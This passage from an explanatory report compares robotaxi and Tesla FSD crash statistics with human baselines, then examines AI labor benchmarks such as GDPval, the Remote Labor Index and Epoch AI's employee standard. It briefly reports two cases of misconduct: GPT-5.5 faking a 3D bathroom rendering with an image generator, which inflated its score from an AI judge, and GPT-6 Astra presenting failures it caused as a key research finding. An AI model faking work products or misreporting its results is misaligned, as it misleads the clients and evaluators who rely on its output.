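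Larger datasets help in comparing rates of less common kinds of crash. In the IIHS study, driverless Waymos had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists. That rate was 19% higher than the human one, but the confidence interval ran from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's own data to June 2026 contain nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 it estimates human drivers would have had.

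### Insurance claims and newer cars

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which people make against whoever they hold responsible for a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the results for 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall.

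Many people's cars lack the modern safety equipment that Waymo's cars have, so the researchers also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that the newer cars had very roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than the average human-driven car, so better equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's lead.

Liability claims also reflect fault, which crash counts leave out. In the two-car crashes that IIHS studied, Waymos ran into the back of another car twice, while other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times. Other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. This is some evidence against the concern that the robotaxis might brake in ways that invite such collisions. In Jang's analysis, which covers several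 companies, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another car from behind in more serious rear-end crashes.

### Ride-hail drivers and the dispute with Cummings

Uber and Lyft drivers do much the same job as a Waymo in much the same places, so they are arguably a fairer baseline than all drivers, but estimates of their crash rate differ. In a 2023 report for Cruise, Flannagan and colleagues used sensor data from San Francisco cars that mostly carried ride-hail passengers, and found 64.9 crashes per million miles. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used crashes that Uber had reported to a California regulator, and found 15.5 per million miles.

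Waymo looks much safer than the first group of drivers and about the same as the second. The table adds two baselines built from police records. The first two rows include every contact that Waymo reported in San Francisco, however minor, and the last two include all of these except contacts with parked Waymos.

| Human baseline | Human rate | Waymo rate | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
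| Ride-hail cars with sensors | 64.9 | 19.4 | 70% lower |
| Uber's reported crashes, 2020 | 15.5 | 14.1 | 9% lower |
| San Francisco police reports, adjusted for unreported crashes | 10.5 | 16.5 | 57% higher |
| National police reports, unadjusted | 4.1 | 16.5 | 4 times as high |

All of these comparisons are imperfect. The sensor study probably includes curb strikes that caused no damage, which a robotaxi company would not have to report. Nobody outside the regulator knows exactly how severe a crash had to be before Uber was required to report it. The adjustment in the third row uses a national estimate of unreported crashes, which may be too low for California.

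The last row corresponds to a published dispute. Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, compared Waymo's reported contacts in California with national police-reported crashes and concluded that Waymo crashed at four times the rate of human drivers. Kusano and colleagues replied that this compares every reported Waymo contact, however minor, with only the more serious human crashes. They also objected that Cummings had mixed driverless cars with ones that had a safety driver aboard. When they counted only Waymo crashes with a police report, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 1.7 per million miles, 71% lower than the rate for human drivers there.

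Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, but their main objection is correct. Cummings's ratio has the same fault as the 7.4 per million calculated from the IIHS data. Their own alternative for San Francisco was weak evidence at the time because it relied on three crashes. They also concede that comparisons of all contacts, including minor ones, are inconclusive. Across Waymo's cities, they found 8.8 contacts per million miles for Waymo and an estimated 9.67 for human drivers, a difference well within the margin of error. Waymo's clear advantage is in crashes serious enough to involve the police, an injury or an airbag.

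### Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles

In January 2026 a dispute broke out over deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. Zipper (2026) reported in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Waymo cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 63.5 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Americans overall drive about 80 million miles per death. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that miles per death was the most accurate measure of safety available, and by that measure Waymo looked worse than human drivers.

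The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper's Bloomberg article, points out that the article originally said human drivers travel 123 million miles per death, although the official rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles works out to about 80 million. Bloomberg corrected the number on January 20.

The more important objection was that Zipper measured miles per death for human drivers but miles per fatal crash each car was in for Waymo, which makes Waymo look worse. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, together they have driven 200,000 miles per death, but each has driven only 100,000 miles per fatal crash it was in. The Argument calculated that human-driven cars travel about 56 million miles for each fatal crash they are in, slightly less than Waymo's 63.5 million.

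Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, prefers to divide each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. One of Waymo's fatal crashes involved three vehicles and the other seven, so Waymo's share is a third of a death plus a seventh, or just under half a death.

| Method | Waymo | People | Waymo's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's fatal crashes, people's deaths | 63.5 million miles | 80 million miles | 26% higher |
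| Fatal crashes for both | 63.5 million miles | 56 million miles | 12% lower |
| Shared deaths for both | About 270 million miles | 80 million miles | 70% lower |

Only the last two rows compare equivalent measures, and neither is good evidence because both depend on just two events. If Waymo's cars were in fatal crashes at the same rate as human-driven cars, they would average 2.3 in 127 million miles and have two or fewer about 60% of the time. A fleet twice as dangerous would have two or fewer about 17% of the time, and a fleet half as dangerous would have two or more about 31% of the time. One more fatal crash would have turned the 12% advantage in the middle row into a 32% disadvantage.

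The circumstances of the two fatal crashes also don't show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers, because a human in the Waymo's place might have been in both. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a light, including a Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and then a different car hit and killed the motorcyclist.

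Koopman estimates in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would take about 300 million miles without a death to show that a fleet has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet with exactly that rate would average three fatal crashes in 300 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. If a death occurs, the fleet must drive farther to show the same thing. Koopman told Zipper that a clear comparison with people might take about 2 billion miles. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, agrees that the company has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

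The Argument therefore relies on more common events, arguing that if Waymos cause far fewer injuries and set off far fewer airbags, they will probably cause fewer deaths as well. This inference is sensible, but it assumes that the crashes Waymo fails to avoid are not unusually deadly. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that they could be, because robotaxi passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts. In the IIHS study, 5 of the 33 occupied Waymos in police-reportable crashes had at least one unbelted passenger.

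There were already enough injury and airbag data to tell whether a Waymo trip was more likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one, although Zipper concluded that no one yet knew this about robotaxis. He was right that there were too few fatality data to reach a verdict. Liu had complained to Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of the subject. The IIHS study provided an independent analysis six months later, though it relied on Waymo for the mileage.

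### Empty cars

A Waymo on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside to injure, and Koopman notes that Waymos are empty for about half their miles in California. If they carry one passenger the rest of the time, they have on average a third as many occupants as a taxi that always has a driver and carries one passenger half the time. Koopman would therefore expect a third as much harm to occupants even if the two crashed equally often.

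Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 police-reportable crashes involved an empty Waymo. Of these, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers aboard. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of automated and human-driven cars cause an injury.

Correcting for this shrinks Waymo's lead but leaves most of it. If the empty cars in the IIHS study had crashed with the same consequences as the occupied ones, Waymo's injury rate would have been roughly 74% lower than the human rate, not 81%. The 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes includes crashes without injuries, so occupancy affects it much less. Waymo also points to airbags, which go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82% rarer than for human drivers.

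Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo should want the correction, because they will be in the car. A city counting injuries on its streets may not, because having no one in the car to be hurt is a real benefit.

### Remote staff and software updates

Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help with confusing situations. Cummings argues that a company cannot show its cars are safe without explaining how much its staff intervene. Waymo replies that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice, but outsiders cannot learn from the audit how often the cars ask for help. Crash rates measure the safety of the whole service, staff included, which is what passengers and pedestrians need to know. They do not show how well the software would drive alone, or whether the staff could cope if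 many cars needed help at once. They also do not count blocked traffic, such as when many Waymos stopped in intersections during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

Each software update changes the driver, which raises a different doubt. Liu questions whether it makes sense to pool the records of several versions, and Koopman would restart the count after every major update. Waymo replies that it tests each version before release and that most of its miles are recent. Its published figures support the second point. In the edition with data to December 2025, Waymo claimed 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 544 fewer, over about 171 million miles. Subtracting that edition from the current one leaves about 64 injury crashes in the latest 100 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 360. That is also about 82% fewer, but the calculation is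 rough because Waymo changes its human baseline between editions.

A steady record doesn't guarantee that next week's software update will be safe, but Waymo would probably notice a bad one quickly if it affected ordinary crashes. Its cars drive nearly 4 million miles a week and have two or three injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 15 for human drivers. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the increase would be clear within a week or two. Rare failures could take much longer to appear in crash data. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had been driving past stopped school buses, which is dangerous but may not cause a crash for millions of miles.

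### Sober, attentive drivers as the standard

The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average shows that Waymo drives better than people typically do, but doesn't show that it drives better than people who are sober and attentive. They regard both comparisons as legitimate. The second is hard to make because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

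If, hypothetically, impaired and distracted driving made up 10% of miles but caused 40% of crashes, the crash rate over the other 90% of miles would be one-third below average. Waymo's police-reportable crash rate, which is 68% below average, would then be 52% below that of careful drivers. Careful drivers would match Waymo only if their crash rate were about two-thirds below average.

Waymo has compared its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the road, but only in simulated emergencies. That model is closer than the average driver to the right baseline for a sober, careful person deciding whether to drive home or take a Waymo. The average driver is more relevant to a regulator deciding whether to allow the service, because the trips Waymo replaces include some by drunk and distracted drivers.

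### Deaths per person and extra driving

Per-mile crash rates don't account for changes in how much people drive. Koopman argues that countries should judge road safety by deaths per person, because a safer car can still do harm if people travel much farther in it. In Zipper's example, self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers but increase total driving by 30%, so crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

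If robotaxis did all the driving and reduced injury crashes per mile by 82%, the same 30% increase in driving would still leave 77% fewer injury crashes (0.18 × 1.3 = 0.23). Waymo says total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel out its safety benefit, but this understates the growth required. If robotaxis replaced all human drivers, people could travel more than five times as far before injury crashes returned to their old level.

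Whether a Waymo ride prevents injuries depends on how the passenger would otherwise have traveled. A ride that replaces a human-driven taxi probably prevents some, while one that replaces a train or bus trip adds a car to the road and probably causes some. The counterfactual baseline is therefore the alternative trip, which the crash data don't record. The Argument accepts that the effect on public transit is important but considers it separate from whether Waymos are safe.

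Zipper also compares robotaxis with other ways to reduce deaths, such as speed limiters, protected bike lanes and smaller cars, and doubts that robotaxis are the best value. The Argument replies that taxpayers don't pay for Waymo and that a city can allow robotaxis and build bike lanes as well. Zipper's comparison would matter more if officials put off the other measures because they expected self-driving cars to solve the problem.

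### Waymo and other robotaxi companies

Zipper and The Argument disagree partly because Zipper wrote about robotaxis in general, while The Argument defended Waymo. Waymo's results do not carry over to its competitors. Chen and Shladover found that Waymo had a lower crash rate than San Francisco's Uber drivers, but that Cruise, which ran driverless cars in the same city until October 2023, had a significantly higher rate than those drivers.

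IIHS warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal crash-reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo volunteers enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS counted 10 police-reportable crashes by Zoox cars between 2021 and 2024, but without the mileage, it could not tell whether they crashed more or less often than human drivers.

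## Tesla's crash figures and the drivers they are compared with

Tesla publishes crash rates for two products. One is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns, but the car's owner must stay ready to take over. The other is its robotaxi service, where some cars have nobody aboard to take over. FSD's crash rate therefore measures the software and driver together, while the driverless robotaxis' rate measures the software with occasional help from remote staff.

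In November 2025, Tesla reported that cars using FSD on North American highways went 8.9 million miles per major collision, compared with a US average of 1.5 million. Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or a similar single-use restraint. Tesla also gave a figure for its own cars driven manually, and FSD's lead over that baseline is much smaller.

### How Tesla calculates the US average

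Tesla says it calculates the average from two federal sources. It divides the total miles that all vehicles drove by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the totals as about 3.3 trillion miles and nearly 5 million major collisions, or one collision per 660,000 miles.

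The federal data do not separate highways from other roads in the way Tesla does, so Tesla uses the split among its own customers. If manually driven Teslas crash half as often on highways as they do overall, Tesla assumes the same is true of all American cars. It estimates minor collisions in a similar way. Manually driven Teslas have about three minor collisions for every major one, so Tesla multiplies the national rate of major collisions by about three. Its US average for minor collisions is therefore not based on any count of minor collisions in other makes of car.

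Tesla considers its fleet a reasonable guide because it has over three million cars in the US, spread across every state. But a large fleet can still differ from the national one in who drives the cars and where.

### Koopman's recalculation

Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* compares the 8.9 million miles with both baselines. The second baseline is manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

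| Highway baseline | Miles per major collision | Distance with FSD, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| US average | 1.5 million | 5.9 times |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 5 million | 1.8 times |

Over 8.9 million highway miles, average American cars would have about six major collisions, manually driven Teslas about two, and Teslas using FSD one. Manually driven Teslas therefore already show about four of the five fewer collisions that FSD has relative to the US average.

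Some of Tesla's advantage over the US average may reflect who drives its cars or how it counts crashes. Tesla gives figures for its pre-2014 cars, which lack active safety features and are about as old as the average American car. Off the highway, they went 776,000 miles per major collision, compared with 505,000 for the US average. Modern safety equipment can't explain that gap. Koopman suggests that Tesla's drivers may be better, that they may drive in safer places, or that Tesla may be missing some crashes.

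### Which way the other mismatches push

Two mismatches make FSD look better against the US average but have little effect on the comparison with other Teslas. The first is the age of the cars. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks equipment that is now standard, so almost any new car would have a better crash record.

Tesla's figures and the US average also define a major collision differently. If two cars collide and one is towed away but no airbag deploys, both cars count toward the US average. If one of them is a Tesla using FSD, Tesla does not count it as a major collision. In a June 2026 letter released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators cited a Reuters investigation and argued that Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag crashes. Tesla says the towing data come closest to its own definition.

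Some features of Tesla's comparison make the average driver look safer, which makes the result less favorable to Tesla. The mileage total includes heavy trucks and motorcycles, but the crash total leaves out crashes where no passenger vehicle was towed. The crash total also misses some crashes that are never reported to the police, though police probably hear about most crashes serious enough for a vehicle to be towed.

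Other mismatches affect both comparisons. People choose when to use FSD and probably choose easier miles. Koopman cites reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. If the owner crashes a minute later, it counts as a manual-driving crash.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Koopman argues that a driver can need more than five seconds to deal with an unexpected danger, so the shorter window probably leaves out some crashes that FSD helped cause. The longer window would include more of them, but also some that had nothing to do with FSD.

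Tesla also relies on its cars to report crashes automatically, and a violent crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Missing reports make Tesla look safer relative to the US average, but crashes of manually driven Teslas can go unreported in the same way.

### Tesla's comparison within its own fleet

Tesla replies that the comparison with manually driven Teslas is "the most direct and statistically valid" because the same equipment records both groups. It says this comparison alone shows a clear benefit. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, gives the detailed figures. They cover North America from January to October 2025, and the FSD group includes only cars with Hardware 4, a newer computer.

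| Road | Manual, major collisions per million miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% lower |
| Arterial roads | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector roads | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% lower |
| Local roads | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% lower |

Separating highways from other roads matters because 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. With all roads combined, FSD's major collision rate was 61% lower than the manual rate. But at the manual rates in the table, people driving the same number of miles on each type of road would have had about 753 major collisions. Cars using FSD had 382, or 49% fewer.

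The five-second rule alone could explain this difference only if Tesla had missed about 370 FSD collisions, nearly as many as it counted. That seems unlikely, but FSD being used in easier driving conditions could explain more of the difference. Tesla concedes that it did not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and it describes the results as associations rather than causal estimates. The manual group also includes older Teslas.

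Koopman concluded in November 2025 that a fair comparison might or might not show that driving with FSD on is more dangerous than driving with it off. The later breakdown by road makes it less likely that FSD is more dangerous, but does not rule it out. Tesla could get much better evidence by giving a random group of owners free access to FSD and comparing all their driving with that of owners who did not get it.

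*特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (IT之家, July 2026) reported newer US figures of 5.5 million miles per major collision with FSD and 2.2 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, a ratio of 2.5. For minor collisions, the figures were 1.6 million and 717,000 miles, a ratio of 2.2. These figures appear to combine all roads, so part of the advantage again comes from FSD's larger share of highway miles.

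Tesla still puts the comparison with the US average first. According to *特斯拉发布影响力报告* (于 and 云, 2026), Tesla's annual impact report says that driver assistance cuts major collisions to an eighth of that average. In the figures from July, a manually driven Tesla already goes about 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average car, and FSD multiplies that distance by 2.5, which together give the roughly eightfold difference.

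*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that Tesla's claim had grown to nine times fewer crashes by late November. Motorhead argues that FSD is getting worse, but also notes that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in a year. At 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall rate of major collisions by about 7%, even if no type of road had become more dangerous. Motorhead also found that federal reports of Tesla driver-assistance crashes in which airbags deployed rose by 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere. Regulators don't collect the matching mileage, so those increases could reflect more driving, more dangerous driving or both.

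### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

By mid-January 2026, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had driven an estimated 800,000 miles and had 14 reported crashes, or one per 57,000 miles. The Next Web compared this with the 5.3 million miles per collision that Tesla was then reporting for FSD, but the two figures are not comparable because the first includes slight contacts and the second includes only collisions in which airbags deployed. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explains that moving the robotaxis' safety monitors from the driver's seat to the passenger seat put the cars under stricter crash-reporting rules.

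Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, compared the 14 crashes with two human crash rates. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) added a third, which includes an estimate of unreported crashes.

| Human baseline | Miles per crash | Human crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's rate relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
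| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 times |
| Tesla's US average for minor collisions | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 times |
| Including unreported crashes | 200,000 | 4.0 | 3.5 times |

The first row compares every contact Tesla reported with only the human crashes reported to police, the same mistake Cummings made with Waymo. Two of Tesla's five most recent crashes involved a car backing into a fixed object at 1 or 2 mph. The 500,000-mile figure also seems to treat a collision between two cars as one crash rather than two. At the national rate of 3.3 crashed cars per million miles, human drivers would have had 2.6 crashes over the same distance, and Tesla's rate would be 5.3 times theirs.

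The comparison in the second row is fairer but still mismatched, because Tesla counts a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph). Backing into something at 2 mph would not qualify. Of the five crashes, a 17 mph crash into a fixed object probably qualifies, and two others, with a bus and a heavy truck, might, depending on how fast those vehicles were moving. If the five are typical, between three and eight of the 14 would qualify, compared with 3.5 expected from human drivers. By Tesla's definition, its robotaxis might have been anywhere from about as safe as the average driver to more than twice as dangerous.

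All 14 crashes, however, happened with a safety monitor aboard whose job was to prevent them, so the software alone might have had more. Nobody outside Tesla knows how often the monitors stepped in.

### Driverless robotaxis in late 2026

In July, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported Tesla's claim about its cars without monitors. The word "notable" mattered because Motorhead's count of federal reports includes three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September, for a total of 24 in nearly 2 million miles.

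The driverless cars had roughly nine crashes in their first half million miles and 15 in the next 1.5 million. Motorhead calls this increase in crashes a surge, but the rate fell from about one per 55,000 miles to one per 100,000. Although that fall could be due to chance, it is not evidence that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

Over the whole period, the driverless cars crashed once per 83,000 miles, less often than the cars with monitors had in Austin. The software and the service area had also changed, so the difference doesn't show that the monitors were useless. Remote staff sometimes drive the cars. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since the driverless service began. It found no such crashes in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

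Tesla's own report on the driverless service uses a much more favorable metric. Tesla reported no injuries or airbag deployments over 4.99 million km (3.1 million miles) up to October 18, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-written news brief. Tesla would expect human drivers to have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over that distance.

The claim of no injuries is disputable. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a September case in Dallas in which a robotaxi hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. Tesla classed it in its filing as a minor injury with hospitalization. The case could arguably be left out of a comparison with police data, because few human drivers would report a pothole to the police, but "no injuries" is still too strong.

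Even with that case included, one injury crash is far fewer than the expected nine, but nine may be too high. At the human injury rate in the IIHS study of Waymo, about 1.5 per million miles, people would have had between four and five injury crashes. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have one or none about 5% of the time. Tesla's service also closes between midnight and 6 a.m., when more drivers are drunk or tired, and the brief doesn't say whether the human figures exclude those hours. The early injury record is encouraging, but it covers about 1% of the distance Waymo has driven.

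The count of Cybercab crashes has no baseline. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the cars' first two months in service. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of the eight crashes happened while the cars were operating without a driver, at no more than about 8 km/h, and the two with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard. Without the miles driven in each mode, it is unclear whether eight crashes is a high number or a low one.

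### Buying the car, switching FSD on and removing the driver

Someone choosing a new car needs to know how a Tesla compares with other new cars of a similar type. The US average doesn't show this because it mostly reflects old cars, and comparing Teslas with each other doesn't show it either. Insurance records are more useful because insurers cover every make. Koopman describes Tesla's record on injury and medical claims as lackluster, which would be surprising if Teslas were several times safer than their rivals.

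For an owner deciding whether to switch FSD on, the relevant comparison is with manually driven Teslas on the same type of road. It suggests that FSD benefits an attentive driver on an ordinary trip. It is less helpful on a snowy night, because the figures don't show how FSD performs in conditions where most owners may prefer to drive themselves.

Neither FSD comparison can show whether Tesla should remove the driver. The Next Web's figure of about 25 miles between interventions implies that owners take over about 220,000 times in the 5.5 million miles between major collisions. If only one intervention in 10,000 prevented a major collision, FSD without a driver would have had 23 major collisions over that distance instead of one, nearly three times the US average. A regulator deciding whether to allow driverless cars needs the crash record of cars without anyone aboard to take over, compared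 with that of people driving on the same streets at the same hours.

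## Paid work, costs and employment as tests of economic usefulness

A robotaxi that rarely crashes can still lose money, and a machine that can do a job may cost more than the person who does it now. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

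Calling a system economically useful can mean four things: a client would accept its work, the work costs less than the alternative, firms that use the system produce more, or the economy as a whole changes. A system can pass one of these tests and fail the next. A client may accept a report that took longer to check than a person would have taken to write it. A firm may save its staff an hour a day and produce nothing extra. A firm may also grow by taking customers from another, leaving total output unchanged.

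### Two tests launched in autumn 2025

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of paid office work, which covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

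For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's product with the human one without being told which was which. They spent over an hour on each comparison, then picked the better product or called a tie. The blinding sometimes failed, as when xAI's Grok referred to itself by name. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

That is near parity, but ties count as wins for the model. If a model exactly as good as the professionals tied in 20% of comparisons and won half of the rest, it would score 60%.

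*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 of them, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including product designs, architectural plans, animated advertisements and web games. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9, and cost $633 on average. Three evaluators voted on whether each AI product met the brief as well as the freelancer's did, and so would be acceptable to a reasonable client.

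The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheap ones.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't show that evaluators would agree about borderline work, which becomes more common as models improve.

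### Why the same model did well on one test and failed the other

OpenAI's GPT-5 took both tests.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Self-contained office tasks | Whole freelance projects, many of them visual |
| Graders | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators, three per project |
| Did graders know which product was the human's? | No | Yes |
| Pass mark | At least as good as the professional's | At least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client |
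| GPT-5's score | 39% | 1.7% |

A stricter pass mark cannot explain the gap. When other experts re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost on GDPval, they rated about 29% of its products bad or catastrophic, about 48% usable but weaker than the professional's, and 23% better. On those figures, a client who wanted only acceptable work would have accepted GPT-5's product about 82% of the time across all tasks.

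Project length does not seem to explain the models' failures on freelance work. When newer models took the freelance test in 2026, their success did not fall as projects got longer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, although models did worse on longer GDPval tasks. The newer models failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a professional, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

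Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval includes many documents and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects include a lot of video, audio and 3D design, which agents in 2025 could barely inspect. One agent delivered an eight-second video to a client who had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues rated 45.6% of the AI work products poor in quality and 35.7% incomplete, and some were both.

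GDPval also gives models unusually clear instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. Both tests exclude work that involves talking to clients or colleagues, so neither score covers a whole job.

In 2025, GPT-5 could reasonably have impressed a manager whose staff write reports and been ignored by the owner of an animation studio. Commentators often left out this difference between types of work. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* stated that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks", although the projects behind that figure came from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

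### Scores in 2026

The freelance scores rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2%, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the 41.3% figure from Anthropic's published comparisons, which put Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

The success rate in November was 16 times that of Manus a year earlier, but the share of projects that failed had fallen only from 97.5% to 58.7%. The sample of 240 projects is also small, so sampling error alone is about six points either way for Fable 5.2.

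Better models account for only part of the rise. The original test allowed agents $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the Center for AI Safety was allowing $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and giving agents 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize the first one's drafts. As with METR's time horizons, measuring how much the models themselves improved would require rerunning the older models under the new conditions.

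Fable 5's early score was 16.1%, but 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and that the score would have fallen to 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22. The final score implies that it passed three of them. Import AI (2026), a newsletter that used the early figure, described the economic question as a race between growth in AI's abilities and growth in the work where people keep a comparative advantage.

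The choice of grader mattered more than the missing projects. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while humans gave it 6.3%. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a bathroom rendering, which a judge can detect only by opening the 3D model.

On GDPval, OpenAI reported 70.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Even if a third of all comparisons were ties, GPT-5.4 would still have won more than it lost. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

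Scores are low again on a newer test, GDPx, where the best model got 12%. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake, because AI revenue will come mainly from the fields that profit most from very capable models. They test chip design, quantitative trading, biology and eight other fields, and leave out government and real estate. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. The choice of fields in GDPx suits an investor looking for the most profitable uses, but a labor economist would want the ordinary office work it leaves out.

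### Epoch AI's standard for its own employees

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which avoided the problem of choosing representative tasks. In November 2026, Hong found that Fable 5.2 met an average of 82% of the criteria Epoch applies to employees and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's Capabilities Index. No model met the full standard for employees, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center, so whether a model counted as "human level" depended on whether Epoch compared it with an employee or a contractor.

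A score of 65% does not mean that a model has done 65% of the work, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who trusted the rest of the report.

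OpenAI advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Epoch's result gives buyers reason to test that claim on their own work, but doesn't refute it, since a small research group may expect more than a typical office and its tasks may be harder.

### The cost of checking

A product that a client would accept saves money only if finding out that it is acceptable is cheap. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the cost when an expert reviews a model's product and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

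expected cost = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the cost of running the model, *R* the cost of the review, *H* the cost of the expert's own work, and *w* the share of tasks on which the model's product is good enough.

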